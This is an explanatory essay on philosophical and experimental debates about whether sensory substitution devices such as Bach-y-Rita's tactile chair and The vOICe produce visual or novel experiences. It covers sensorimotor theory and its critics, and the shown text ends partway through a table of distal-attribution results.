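# Do Sensory Substitution and Augmentation Devices Give Their Users New Qualities of Experience?

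## How the devices work and what would count as a new quality

Sensory substitution delivers the information of a missing or blocked sense through one that still works. For example, a blind person wears a camera, and a computer turns its picture into vibrations on the skin or sounds in headphones. Here sight is the substituted sense, and touch or hearing is the substituting sense. Sensory augmentation uses much the same equipment for information that no human sense normally carries, such as the direction of magnetic north. Engineers have built substitution devices since the early 1960s, mostly for blind or deaf people. Philosophers and psychologists took an interest because the devices bear on what makes seeing feel different from hearing or touching, a question that is hard to test otherwise.

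There is something it is like to see a ripe tomato, and it differs from what it is like to hear a bell or feel a phone buzz. Philosophers call this the phenomenal character, or quality, of an experience, and they call a single such quality a quale (plural qualia). Qualities seem to come in families, one for each sense, or sensory modality, since red resembles blue far more than it resembles a trumpet note. When someone uses a substitution device, it is no longer obvious which family their experience belongs to. A camera picks up light from the tomato, but the nerve endings that respond are in the skin of the user's back, and a practised user can still work out what the object is and where it is. The user's experience might have the quality of sight, of touch, or some other quality.

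Sight is the sense most commonly replaced, but Auvray (2025), in *Sensory Substitution*, also lists devices that replace hearing, balance and proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are). Eagleman and Perrotta (2023), in *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, divide augmentation into sensory expansion and sensory addition. Sensory expansion widens a sense that people already have, as when a wristband vibrates in response to infrared light. Sensory addition supplies a sense that they lack, such as one for magnetic fields.

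### Pictures on the skin

Much of the argument began with a dental chair that Paul Bach-y-Rita, a neuroscientist in San Francisco, and his group converted by fitting its back with a 20 by 20 grid of solenoids (small electromagnets, each driving a pin). Bach-y-Rita, Collins and colleagues (1969) announced the system in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection*. The pins had tips 1 mm across and stood 12 mm apart, so the grid covered a patch of back about 25 cm square. A television camera on a tripod supplied the picture. Each pin vibrated 60 times a second if its part of the picture was bright and stayed still if it was dark, with no levels in between. A white square on a black ground produced a vibrating square on the skin, and when the camera panned, the square slid across the back.

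In the 1990s Bach-y-Rita and his collaborators moved the display to the tongue, which is dense with touch receptors. Their device, the BrainPort, has a small grid of electrodes in place of the pins. Bright points in the picture give strong stimulation at the corresponding points on the tongue, grey gives medium stimulation and black gives none. Eagleman and Perrotta compare the feeling to popping candy. They put the user's acuity at about 20/800, meaning that users can make out from 20 feet what a person with normal sight can make out from 800. The US Food and Drug Administration's *De Novo Classification Request for BrainPort V100* reviews a one-year trial in which blind users had to reach out and touch whichever object the tester named from a row of four: a softball, a coffee mug, a plastic banana and a highlighter pen. Of the 75 people enrolled, 57 finished the year, and 52 of those chose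 correctly at least half the time, where guessing would give a quarter.

The same electrode grid is also used in a device for people who have lost their sense of balance. A sensor measures the tilt of the head, and the tingling spot moves toward the tip of the tongue when the head tips forward and toward the back when it tips back. The same kind of tingle on the same patch of tongue can therefore stand for a coffee mug or a lean to the left. If a mug and a lean come to feel different in kind to trained users, the stimulus and the nerves cannot fully explain the difference.

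### Pictures as sound

The ear has no surface on which to lay out a picture, so a device that uses hearing has to spread the picture over time. The vOICe (the capitals stand for "Oh I see") plays a picture one column at a time, from left to right. Peter Meijer set out the coding scheme for his hardware prototype in *An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations* (1992), and software versions still use it. Each pixel in a column has its own tone, and the tones sound together like a chord. Higher pixels have higher-pitched tones, and brighter pixels have louder ones. A click marks the start of each new picture.

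A single white line shows the code at work. The prototype's picture had 64 rows and 64 columns, with 16 levels of grey. Its tones ran from 500 Hz to 5,000 Hz, and one scan took 1.05 seconds, so each column lasted about 16 thousandths of a second. Count the rows from the bottom, from 1 to 64. Meijer tried two ways of spacing the pitches and preferred the one that sounds even to the ear, in which row *i* has the frequency

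*f(i)* = 500 × 10^((*i* − 1)/63) Hz.

Each row then sounds about 3.7 percent higher in frequency than the row beneath it, a little over half a semitone. If the image is a white line on a black background, running from the bottom left corner to the top right, only the bottom pixel is white in the first column, and the listener hears 500 Hz. Half a second later the scan reaches column 32, where the white pixel is in row 32, and the tone has risen to about 1,550 Hz. The last column sounds at 5,000 Hz. The listener hears a single upward glide of a little more than three octaves, which repeats after the click. Rosie Mestel spelled the sound "ooiieep" in a 1994 *New Scientist* article, reproduced in The vOICe's *Introduction and Overview*.

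A line that falls to the right gives the glide in reverse. A horizontal line gives one steady tone, and a vertical line gives all 64 tones at once for a single column, which The vOICe's *Mini-Tutorial* compares to a brief burst of noise. Real scenes are much harder, and the *Mini-Tutorial* warns beginners that a live view of a street will leave them "totally and utterly confused".

The code also blurs together neighbouring rows near the bottom of the picture. A tone that lasts only 16 milliseconds has no exact pitch, because its energy spreads over roughly 60 Hz, and these rows are only about 19 Hz apart. When Meijer had a computer turn the sounds back into pictures, he could see the blur, but he could still make out a face and a parked car. Lengthening the scan to 2.10 seconds removed most of the blur. A more recent version, which Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray (2021) used in *Training-induced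 plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device*, keeps the range of pitches and the one-second scan but has 176 rows and 664 columns, and the sound moves from the left ear to the right during the scan.

The chair copies shapes, so a circle in the picture becomes a circle on the user's back. The vOICe's code is closer to a convention. Users have to learn, or be told, that a higher pitch means higher in the image and a later sound means further right. According to *Learning visual-to-auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility in image-to-sound mapping*, pitch was matched to height mainly for technical reasons.

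### North and magnetic fields

The compass belt has the simplest code. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* describes the feelSpace belt, which has 16 small motors spaced evenly around the waist and a compass in its control unit. Only the motor that faces north vibrates. A wearer who faces north feels the buzz at the navel, and one who then makes a quarter turn right to face east feels it at the left hip. The buzz is continuous and moves by one motor for every 22.5 degrees of turn.

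The buzz changes systematically as the wearer moves. Psychologists call such regularities sensorimotor contingencies, and one theory of perception holds that conscious perception consists in the mastery of them. To test that theory, König and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, had people train with a belt for seven weeks. A variant by Schumann and O'Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, indicates north through headphones. It alters a sound as a listener's head and ears would if the sound came from a fixed source in the north, so the sound appears to stay put while the head turns.

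A magnet implanted in a fingertip works without a computer. It is at most a few millimetres long and has a protective coating. A steady magnetic field pulls or twists it, and the pull changes as the finger moves. The alternating field around a transformer or a mains motor shakes it at the field's frequency, 50 or 60 times a second depending on the country. Touch receptors in the surrounding tissue respond to the movement. Wearers can notice nearby fields and how strong they are, but the Earth's field is too weak to move the magnet noticeably, so they get no sense of north from it.

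### What the first users could do

Six blind people trained extensively with the chair for the 1969 paper. They aimed and zoomed the camera themselves to find objects and people around the room. In a passage reproduced in Active Archives' *A vision substitution system*, Bach-y-Rita and his group wrote that users spontaneously placed the stimuli outside their bodies, so that the information "seems to come from in front of the camera" and not from the pins. This is called distal attribution, which means perceiving the source of a signal as an object out in space and not as a stimulus on the body.

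White, Saunders and colleagues, working in the same laboratory, gave a fuller account the next year in *Seeing with the skin* (1970). They tested 25 people who had been blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people, though not everyone did every task. Nearly all could immediately do the simplest tasks, such as centring a white disc or following a moving stripe, and blind and sighted people did equally well on them.

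People needed training to tell a circle from a square or a triangle, and how much they needed depended on whether they could move the camera. With a still camera and no feedback, they remained near chance after 60 trials. With a still camera and feedback, they reached 60 percent correct after 54 trials and took about six seconds per answer. With feedback and a camera they could pan, they were 100 percent correct by the third block of 18 trials and answered within a second. Since the last two conditions both included feedback, panning itself seems to have helped a good deal.

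Seven people, all blind from birth, trained for more than 40 hours each. They learned to identify about 25 objects, including a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take 15 minutes to identify the first time, but often took under 10 seconds by the fifth, and they learned each new object faster than the last. They could then describe objects on a table, including ones that were partly hidden by others. One useful clue was that objects further back on the table appeared higher in the picture. In another test, six blind users and six sighted people judged whether a grating of black and white lines was vertical or horizontal. The sighted people looked at the same 400-point picture on a screen. The two groups together made one mistake in 480 judgments. On a harder task, judging the direction in which a checkerboard slanted away, the blind users were right 83 percent of the time and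 took 8.4 seconds, compared with 97 percent and 2.8 seconds for the sighted people. The blind users were slower partly because they had to turn two wheels on the tripod to move the camera.

Some users ducked when a sudden turn of the zoom lever made the pattern on their backs swell. One blind user, a psychologist who had for years taught students that an object's image grows as it comes nearer, felt this happen in the chair and had what White and colleagues call a genuine "aha" experience. The two middle columns of pins were at least twice as far apart as the others, yet nobody noticed the gap. A stripe crossing the middle seemed to move smoothly, though it covered double the distance on the skin in the same time. The spatial layout people perceived, at least, matched the picture rather than the spacing of the pins on their backs.

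Later writers most often cite the finding that people described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. White and colleagues proposed that a precise match between one's own movements and the changes in the input is necessary and sufficient for attributing sensations to a stable outside world. If they were right, breaking the match should make the experience seem to come from within the body again. They offered this as a plausible hypothesis and did not report how many users described the shift from feelings to objects, or how often. They also found that experienced users could judge the gratings quickly with a still camera, so not every judgment requires movement.

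### New information, new skill, new quality

Results like these do not by themselves show that people saw with their skin, because a device can give its user something new without giving a new kind of experience. White and colleagues rightly put the verb in quotation marks when they wrote that they had asked users to describe what they "saw".

A device can give its user new information without giving them a new quality of experience. The belt supplies the direction of north, but so does a pocket compass, and nobody thinks that reading a compass is a new way of experiencing the world. Information does not need a perceiver. When Meijer's computer recovered a face from one second of sound, the information about the face was all in the signal, though no one had heard the sound as a face.

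A new skill is the ability to use the signal. It can be slow and deliberate, as when a beginner in the chair takes a quarter of an hour to identify a coffee cup, or automatic, which in psychology means that it is fast, needs little effort and is hard to suppress. It can also be useful in a job. *Seeing With the Brain* (Bach-y-Rita and colleagues, 2003) describes a blind worker on an electronics assembly line who inspected and assembled parts using an array of 100 vibrating points against his abdomen. Still, a skill can be fast and useful without changing how the signal feels. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Geldard taught people an alphabet of buzzes from five vibrators on the chest. White and colleagues report that after a few hours of training, his trainees were about twice as fast as proficient Morse operators, but there is no reason to think that the buzzes stopped feeling like buzzes.

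A quality can be new in more than one sense. If someone blind from birth came to have visual experience through the chair, the quality would be new to that person but familiar to most other people, whereas a felt quality of north would be new to everyone. New qualities also differ in how far they depart from familiar ones. The tingle of an electrode grid may be unlike anything a first-time user has felt on the tongue, but it is still a kind of touch, just as the new taste of an unfamiliar fruit is still a taste. The more interesting claim is that a device produces an experience as unlike touch as sound is.

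Distal attribution concerns where an object seems to be, not what perceiving it is like, so it does not settle whether users have a new quality of experience. Someone who taps a kerb with a cane feels the kerb at the end of the cane, but still feels it by touch. The users who reported objects in front of them may likewise have perceived them through a sense they already had. Their startled ducking does not settle the question either, since people flinch from looming sounds as well as looming sights.

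There are four views about what a practised user of the chair or The vOICe experiences. On the deference view, the experience takes on the character of the substituted sense, so a blind user comes to have something like visual experience. On the dominance view, it keeps the character of the substituting sense however skilled the user becomes, and the user perceives shapes and distances by touch or hearing. On the mixed view, it combines features of both senses or has a character that belongs to no existing sense. Auvray thinks opinion in the field has begun to converge on this view. On the code-reading view, users learn to interpret the signal much as people learn to read print, and the device adds no perceptual quality beyond those of the raw signal.

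The last of these is close to the dominance view, since on both views the buzz still feels like a buzz. But a defender of dominance can accept that practice lets users perceive objects directly, as the person with the cane does, whereas on the code-reading view practice teaches them to decipher a signal about objects.

People have no natural sense of north, so a belt wearer's experience cannot take on the character of one, and if pigeons have such a sense, nobody knows what it is like. Any quality that the belt or the magnet adds would have to come from touch, come from another sense that people already have, or be new to people. This makes augmentation the better place to look for a quality that no human being has had before. Substitution has a different advantage, because people who lost their sight as adults remember what seeing was like and can say whether using the device feels the same.

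## The view that users come to have the experience of the replaced sense

Bach-y-Rita himself held the deference view, based on how ordinary sight works. Light from a tomato stops at the retina, and the brain receives only trains of nerve impulses, as it does from the ear and the skin. He concluded that people see with the brain, not the eyes, so a brain that gets a picture through the skin could learn to treat it as something seen. In *Seeing With the Brain*, he and his colleagues wrote that their studies showed that touch can supply "the subjective qualities of seeing".

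The same article reports that experienced blind users could make out a wife's or girlfriend's face, or a *Playboy* centrefold, but were disappointed that the pictures didn't move them. Bach-y-Rita described this as a lack of qualia and compared it to understanding swear words in a language learned in adulthood without feeling their force. But he was using "qualia" to mean emotional force. A picture can fail to move someone and still look like a picture, so the users' lack of emotional response is weak evidence about whether their experience was visual.

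The philosopher John Heil came to a similar position in 1983 by asking what a perceiver does with light. In *Beyond vision*, Deroy and Auvray quote his remark that an intelligent user of the device may be said to see "(though perhaps only dimly)". They also report an argument others have used to treat sight as a skill with degrees of mastery. People classify actions by their goals, so seeing with the eyes and seeing with a device are both seeing, just as cutting with a knife and cutting with an axe are both cutting. This is a reasonable way to use the verb "see", but one can accept it and still hold that the user's experience feels like buzzing. The deference view therefore needs a theory that connects what perceivers do to what their experience is like.

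### The sensorimotor theory

O'Regan and Noë (2001) proposed such a theory in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. They argued that the senses differ in their sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which the input changes when the perceiver moves. They rejected an idea that goes back to the physiologist Johannes Müller, who wrote in 1838 that a sensation is visual because it travels along the nerves that run from the eye to a particular part of the brain. They objected that neither the position of a nerve pathway nor the way its cells fire explains why activity there should be like seeing and not like hearing. Riding a horse feels different from riding a motorcycle because the activities differ, and people don't look for a special nerve to explain the difference.

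O'Regan and Noë sort the rules of sight into two groups, one of which comes from the eye itself. If you look at a horizontal line and then turn your eyes upward, the line's image bends on the curved retina and moves away from the centre, where the colour-sensitive cells are most densely packed. If you walk forward the image expands, and if you blink it goes blank. In hearing, blinking makes no difference, turning your head changes the delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other, and stepping toward the source makes the sound louder.

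The remaining rules concern how objects appear to each sense. You see only the near side of a mug, from a particular distance. Its image shrinks as you back away, its far side comes into view as you walk round it, and its colour shifts with the light. By touch, you can close a hand around most of the mug at once, you feel it without a viewpoint, and its shape feels the same in the dark.

O'Regan and Noë give an example of why the nerve pathway might not matter. When the eye moves along a very long straight line, the line's image keeps falling on the same receptors, so the signal stays the same. The signal would stay the same even if the fibres of the optic nerve were scrambled, because this depends on the line being straight and not on how the brain encodes it. Similarly, with Bach-y-Rita's chair, the same pins keep vibrating when the camera pans along a straight edge that crosses the whole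 picture.

O'Regan and Noë hold that the rules must be present and that the perceiver must have mastered them and be exercising that mastery at the time. Mastery is practical know-how of the sort a missile guidance system has when it keeps an evading aircraft in its sights. Awareness also requires using this know-how in thinking and planning. A driver deep in conversation steers by the car ahead without being aware that it is red. O'Regan and Noë accept that experience has a qualitative character, but they deny that there is any further inner property, a quale, for a theory to explain.

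When the camera is mounted on the user's head, the pattern on the skin slides right as the user turns left. The pattern of a door spreads as the user walks toward it and disappears when someone steps in front of it. Walking round a table brings hidden objects into the pattern, and switching off the lamp stops the pins moving. Sight follows these rules, but ordinary touch does not. If such rules make each sense what it is, a user who masters them should come to have something like visual experience, even though the skin and its nerves have not changed. This should happen only when users control the camera, since otherwise their movements have no regular effect on the input. O'Regan and Noë therefore see confirmation of the theory in early reports that objects seemed to be out in front only when users worked the camera themselves.

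Those reports are evidence only about where objects seemed to be. Briscoe (2015) offers a rival explanation of them in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, proposing that the user's perceptual systems have to infer what is causing the stimulation.

I think a better case for the theory involves no device. Some blind people can detect a wall or other large object 30 to 80 cm away, and feel it as a faint touch on the face, like a cobweb. Experiments in the 1940s established that they were hearing reflected sound, and the psychologist Ivo Kohler later anaesthetised blind people's faces and found that the feeling persisted. So an experience produced by hearing can seem to be one of touch. O'Regan and Noë suggest that these echoes change as abruptly over a few centimetres as contact with a veil does, so the rules resemble those of touch. But they also mention a simpler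 explanation, that blind people associate nearby obstacles with knocks to the face, and they note that Kohler's subjects said the touch of a real veil felt quite different.

### Two inputs and two brain areas

Hurley and Noë (2003), in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, applied the sensorimotor theory to the brain. They separate three questions that are often run together. The first, which they call the absolute gap and do not try to close, is why brain activity comes with any experience at all. The other two, the comparative gaps, are why some activity gives visual rather than auditory experience, and why some gives an experience of red rather than green. They think the theory can close these two. If you learn that a certain brain area is active in seeing, you still want to know why activity there should be like seeing. They think this question seems much less pressing once you learn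 that the input expands as the perceiver approaches an object and disappears when something opaque blocks the view. They acknowledge that this is, so far, a difference in how satisfying people find the two explanations.

Hurley and Noë's scheme has two inputs and two areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Input A normally goes to area 1 and gives the A-feeling, and input B normally goes to area 2 and gives the B-feeling. Suppose area 2 stops receiving B and starts receiving A. If the person now has the B-feeling, area 2 has kept its usual character, which Hurley and Noë call cortical dominance. If the person has the A-feeling, area 2 has taken its character from the new input, which they call cortical deference. Their examples are amputees feeling touches to the face in a missing arm, for dominance, and Braille reading by people blind from an early age, for deference.

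The chair is not quite a standard case of cortical deference, because the skin still supplies the same touch areas as before. The rerouting happens outside the body, where a camera connects distant objects to the skin. Hurley and Noë extend cortical deference to cover this, and say that the user's touch cortex comes to produce experience of a visual kind. They expect deference whenever rerouting changes the pattern of sensorimotor contingencies and the person is active enough to learn the new one. They expect dominance to be the exception, occurring when the person is passive or the new input does not vary with anything the person does.

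Many later writers use the same two words for something else. Martin and Le Corre (2015), in *Sensory Substitution is Substitution*, ask whether the experience belongs to the substituted sense (deference) or the substituting one (dominance), whichever brain area is at work. The organiser of an online discussion of their paper, the *Symposium on Martin & Le Corre, "Sensory Substitution Is Substitution"*, pointed out that the two usages come apart. For a device that turns pictures into touch, there are four possible cases:

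| Brain area that produces the experience | What the experience is like | Hurley and Noë's term | Term applied to the senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch cortex | Sight | Cortical deference | Deference |
| Touch cortex | Touch | Cortical dominance | Dominance |
| Visual cortex | Sight | Cortical dominance | Deference |
| Visual cortex | Touch | Cortical deference | Dominance |

The third row is the hardest case. If a trained user's visual cortex responds to the device and the user has sight-like experience as a result, that supports the deference view. But it doesn't support Hurley and Noë's explanation, because the visual cortex would only be doing what it usually does. Müller could easily have accepted the result. Someone can hold the deference view because of the sensorimotor theory or because of the visual cortex's usual role, and evidence for the second reason is not evidence for the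 first.

### How much of sight the device reproduces

The chair a user perceives through the device has no colour, no stereo depth and very few points. O'Regan and Noë reply that seeing comes in degrees. Colour-blind people see, and so do people with one eye or very poor sight, so a user of the device should count as seeing too, though with an experience somewhat different from normal vision. This seems right about resolution. Deroy and Auvray cite a standard eye test on which blind users of a tactile device averaged 40/860, or about 20/430, and someone with eyesight that poor would still have visual experience.

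Colour is harder to set aside. A person who sees no hues still sees light and dark greys, whereas the pins of the chair were either on or off. That leaves shape, size, position and movement, all of which touch can convey. O'Regan and Noë say that the rules governing how objects present themselves have strong links to touch, and that the senses feel different mainly because of the rules that depend on the sense organ. Of these, the device does reproduce the expansion of the image as the user walks forward, but moving the eyes or blinking does nothing, and the picture has no sharp, colourful centre with a coarser surround. So although a head-mounted camera reproduces the rules about objects rather well, it reproduces rather badly the rules that, on their theory, matter more to how seeing feels.

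The vOICe should be even less like vision. It takes a second to play each image as sound, so users may hear the effect of a movement late, and turning the head changes both which tones play and when they play.

A defender of the theory could say that vision does not require the eye-movement rules. The best evidence for this comes from a critic of the theory, the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who in *Is Consciousness Embodied?* cites a woman with relatively normal vision whose eyes have been unable to move since birth. If she can see without those rules, perhaps the user of a camera can too. But rules that someone can lack without losing visual experience are poor candidates for what makes experience visual. The theory has no agreed way to say which rules count or how many are enough, so for now it is a matter of judgement whether using a device is enough like sight.

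### Prinz's criticism

Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, grants that users learn to deal with distant objects but doubts that their experience becomes visual. (Enactive perception is Noë's name for the view that perceiving depends on practical knowledge of the effects of movement.) People who feel the road through a car's wheels perceive something out of reach, yet it still feels like touch. People learn from a smoke alarm that there is smoke, but they do not smell it, and someone born without a sense of smell would not start to smell smoke by hearing an alarm. Prinz guesses that users automatically infer the positions of things from touch, perhaps with accompanying visual images in those who remember seeing.

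I think the smoke alarm example fails as an objection to the sensorimotor theory, which never held that sharing information with a sense is enough to share its experience. The sound of an alarm does not follow the rules of smell. Nor does feeling the road through a car wheel follow the rules of sight, since the wheel has to touch the road, and the road does not shrink with distance or vanish behind other things. Both examples are compatible with the theory, but they weaken the evidence for it. Most of that evidence is users' success in locating and avoiding things, and Prinz shows that such success can come with an entirely tactile experience.

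Prinz also objects to the sensorimotor theory itself. If someone's view is filled with uniform red and then with uniform blue of the same brightness, the two look different, though the available eye movements are the same. If the person looks at a red field with the eyes turned left and then right, the available movements change, but the red looks the same. Prinz concludes that differences in sensorimotor contingencies are neither necessary nor sufficient for differences in the quality of experience.

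O'Regan and Noë have to answer that what matters is knowing how stimulation would change. In an example they borrow from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, a hand resting motionless on a bottle receives very little stimulation, yet the person feels a bottle because the brain is ready for the changes that sliding the hand would bring. Red and blue surfaces likewise change in different ways when the light or the observer moves. Prinz wants proof that altering such a readiness alters the experience. He imagines training people to flick their eyes right whenever they see a certain blue, then retraining them to flick left, and doubts that the blue would look any different. I doubt it too, but the retraining would change only a habit of response, not how blue light varies with movement, so a defender need not expect the colour to change.

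Another of his arguments is harder to answer. A contingency seems to have the form "move like this and you will have that sensation". The rule mentions a sensation, so the sensation must already have some character apart from the rule, and using the rule to explain that character would be circular. A defender could reply that a sensation is nothing but a range of possible movements, but then damage to the systems that control movement should damage experience, and people with motor neurone disease still perceive normally. The other option is to state the rules in terms of physical stimulation of the retina or skin. This avoids the circularity but leaves it unclear why regularities in stimulation should feel like anything, which is the absolute gap that Hurley and Noë had set aside.

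Enactivists have also replied in more general terms. In *Pushing the accelerator on enactive perception*, Barandiaran (2012) counts Prinz among the defenders of preconceptions that survive in old experimental designs, particularly the idea that there is a firm boundary between perception and action. Even if this criticism is fair, sensorimotor theorists still have to explain the red and blue fields.

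The dispute over reversing goggles shows how hard it would be to settle the matter by experiment. The goggles swap left and right, and with enough practice wearers learn to get about in them. Hurley and Noë rely on a 1962 study by the psychologist James Taylor. After much cycling in the goggles, his subject reportedly saw buildings on their correct sides again, though the writing on them still looked reversed until the subject had practised reading. Hurley and Noë take this as a case of know-how changing how things look.

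Prinz sides with the psychologist Charles Harris, who argued that people's sense of where their limbs are adapts, while their vision stays reversed and only becomes familiar. Prinz points out that scholars used to Leonardo's mirror writing read it fluently, though it still looks backwards to them. He adds that even a real change in vision would show only that movement can affect what people see. Watching a speaker's lips also changes which sound people hear, but people don't conclude from this that sight is part of hearing.

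Hurley and Noë reply that if Harris's wearer and Taylor's had exactly the same know-how, their experiences would not differ. They present this as a prediction and accept that it could be difficult to verify once the wearer has adapted. The same difficulty arises with a trained user of the chair. Hurley and Noë infer the quality of the user's experience from the user's skill, but Prinz can accept every fact about the skill and still say that the experience feels like touch.

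## The view that the experience stays in the stimulated sense

Prinz's doubts about the chair belong to the dominance view, which the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey had defended in *A History of the Mind* (1992). Humphrey separates sensation, which concerns what is happening to one's own body, such as a buzz on the skin, from perception, which concerns what is happening in the outside world, such as a mug on a table. The two usually occur together but can vary separately, so a user of the chair could learn to perceive the mug while the sensation stayed a buzz on the back.

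In 1988 the philosopher Mark Leon made a similar point with an example that Deroy and Auvray quote. An oscilloscope displays a sound as a moving line, and someone watching the line can learn about the sound, but nobody would call this hearing with the eyes. The example has the same weakness as Prinz's smoke alarm, because the line does not follow the rules of hearing.

### Block's argument

Ned Block's reply to Hurley and Noë, *Tactile sensation via spatial perception* (2003), avoids this weakness because it does not rely on a comparison with a gauge or an alarm.

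1. Trained users perceive the shapes and positions of things at a distance from their bodies.
2. Hurley and Noë take this as a sign that the users' experience is visual. The inference works only if perceiving things spatially in this way is peculiar to visual experience.
3. It is not peculiar to visual experience, because other senses can be spatial in the same way. Block's example is the sonar of bats, and the blind person's cane is a human one.
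4. So users could perceive distant objects by means of sensations that remain tactile throughout.
5. Spatial perception at a distance therefore does not show that the experience has changed from touch to sight.

Both sides accept the first premise. Hurley and Noë could object to the second, since they rely on a set of sensorimotor rules, not just on users knowing where things are. But Block can reply that these rules are spatial too.

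The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and bats are an awkward example of it. Bats get spatial information from echoes, but nobody knows what that is like for them, so it could be rather like seeing. The cane is a better example because people who use one can describe the experience. A 1974 experiment by Hanley and Goff, which Martin and Le Corre describe, strengthens the example. Blind people and blindfolded sighted people explored objects with two sticks. The angle between the sticks gets smaller as an object of a given size moves away, just as the angle an object takes up at the eye does. The participants still showed size constancy, meaning that they allowed for distance when judging an object's size. So people can perceive size at a distance through their hands, by a geometry much like that of sight, and there is no reason to think that this felt like seeing to the participants.

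Martin and Le Corre object that a stick is attached to the hand, so the brain can treat it as an extension of the body. They explain the rubber hand illusion in a similar way. An experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber one in time with each other, and after a while the person feels the strokes on the rubber hand, which seems to be part of their body. But nothing joins the chair to the mug across the room, either in fact or in appearance, and Martin and Le Corre find it hard to make sense of a touch sensation located in empty space.

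Prinz gives examples in which nothing connects the person to the object, such as feeling roughly how far away a flame or a fan is while moving towards it. But people feel the heat or the draught on their skin, so these are cases of judging distance by touch, not of feeling touch somewhere else. Humphrey's distinction between sensation and perception gives a better answer. Someone who holds that the sensation stays on the back while the perception concerns the mug does not have to place any touch sensation in empty space. The objection therefore counts only against the view that the tactile feeling itself moves outwards.

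Block's argument removes a reason for the deference view, but it does not establish the dominance view. All five steps could be true of users whose experience had become purely spatial, or had taken on a quality unlike that of any familiar sense. A defender of dominance has to add that users begin with plainly tactile experiences, that the skin and its nerves do not change, and that anyone who thinks the quality has changed must provide some evidence.

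Prinz adds that no testimony he has read persuades him that users experience anything visual. He would not believe a person blind from birth who reported visual qualities, because such a person could not recognise them as visual. But for the same reason, a lack of such reports is only weak evidence that people blind from birth have no visual experience with these devices, so Prinz's doubts leave the question open in their case.

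### Keeley's test for telling senses apart

The philosopher Brian Keeley came to the subject through animals. Looking back on his 2002 article, Keeley (2013) mentions vampire bats and snakes that perceive infrared, bees that perceive ultraviolet and shad that perceive ultrasound. A test for telling senses apart has to work for these animals too, and one based on how experience feels does not help with animals such as shad.

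Gray (2012) explains that Keeley therefore drops two criteria that the philosopher Paul Grice had proposed. One is the character of the experience. The other is the kind of property that a sense presents, such as colour for sight. In their place Keeley puts four criteria from neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce animals' natural behaviour. A creature has a particular sense only if it meets all four:

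- **Physics:** there is a definite kind of physical stimulus, such as light or an electric field.
- **Neurobiology:** the creature has an organ that responds to this stimulus and connects to its nervous system in the right way.
- **Behaviour:** the creature can act differently towards things that differ only in this stimulus.
- **Dedication:** evolution or development has fitted the organ to this stimulus in particular.

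The last criterion excludes accidental sensitivities. A person can tell a charged nine-volt battery from a flat one by touching it to the tongue, but people have no electric sense, because the tongue did not evolve to detect electricity. The same is true of the BrainPort and the chair. Their users respond to differences in light, but they do so through the tongue or the skin, which evolved to respond to other things. On Keeley's test, then, a person who uses the chair is using touch. Because the criterion also mentions "development", a child who wore a camera from infancy, and whose nervous system grew up around its signal, might be a harder case.

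This does not directly show what using the chair is like, since Keeley leaves the character of experience out of the test. To conclude that the experience feels like touch, one must also assume that an experience always has the quality usual for the sense that produces it, which defenders of the deference view deny. So although writers often list Keeley with Block and Prinz, his test supports a claim about which sense is at work, not about the quality of the experience. Ross, in *Common sense about qualities and senses*, objects that Keeley fails to show that one can tell senses apart without mentioning qualities. If Ross is right, Keeley's test cannot classify the chair as touch unless we already know what using it feels like.

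### Experiments on distal attribution

Both sides cite distal attribution, the movement of experience from the skin to the object, as evidence. Defenders of the deference view take it to be the beginning of something like sight, while defenders of the dominance view hold that it happens with any tool.

Guarniero, a philosophy graduate who trained with the chair, wrote a much-quoted report about it in 1974. In a passage that Deroy and Auvray reproduce, he wrote that soon after he had learned to scan with the camera, "the sensations no longer felt as if they were on my back", and he became less and less aware of the pins. By then objects had a top and bottom and a left and right side but no depth, and he placed them in an ordered two-dimensional space.

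Guarniero's account supports the deference view less than people sometimes suppose. The buzzing no longer seemed to be on his back, but the objects he perceived had no depth, so it is not clear that they seemed to be at any distance from him. In the passage, he does not mention brightness or anything else that only sight provides.

Not every user has this experience. The 2022 study *The Unfolding Space Glove* tested a device that turns the layout of a scene into vibrations on the hand. After about two hours of use, participants' comments did not indicate distal attribution, though participants did link the vibrations closely to space and to their own movements. Early users of the chair had trained for much longer. *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* (Deroy and Auvray, 2012) reports that people can avoid obstacles with a tactile device within an hour or two, so at least some of the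 skill seems to come before the change in how things feel.

Guarniero also knew that there was a camera and that it pointed at things. In 1986 Epstein and colleagues, including Bach-y-Rita, tested whether people would arrive at the idea of a distant object without being told. *There is something out there* (Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues, 2005) describes the experiment. Blindfolded participants wore a camera on the head and felt its picture as vibrations on one finger. The experimenters told them only that the device was new to them, and asked them to rate several stories about what it might be. Participants noticed that the vibrations depended on their movements, but they did not form the idea of a distant object. Auvray and colleagues thought the design too crude, because Epstein's group counted only the true story as distal attribution, although other stories also involved an outside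 source to some degree.

They therefore ran their own experiment with 60 students in Paris, dividing distal attribution into three parts: realising that the signal depends on one's movements, that an outside object causes it, and that the object has a position in a space where it could also be elsewhere. The students wore headphones with a hidden webcam in a dark room. A program continuously turned the webcam's picture into sound, with higher tones for higher parts of the picture. The experimenters told the students only that they would hear new sounds and would have to judge some explanations of them.

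There were five groups of 12. One group moved a glowing cube on a lever, and another did the same with six small lights on the wall behind. A third could only move their heads and bodies in front of a cube on a table. A fourth held a glowing juggling ball. The fifth, a control group, heard recordings of other people's sessions, so the sounds were unrelated to their own movements. After 15 minutes of guided movement and five of free exploration, everyone rated seven explanations from 0 (not plausible) to 10 (certain). They then moved a sheet of cardboard up and down in front of their faces, which cut off the sound whenever it hid the light, and rated the explanations again. The table gives the average ratings of the four groups whose movements affected the sound.

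| Explanation | What it involves | Before the cardboard | After the cardboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camera on my head films a glowing object and turns the picture into sound (true) | Movement, object, space | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| My movements shift me around an object in virtual reality | Movement, object, space | 5.3 | 4.7 |
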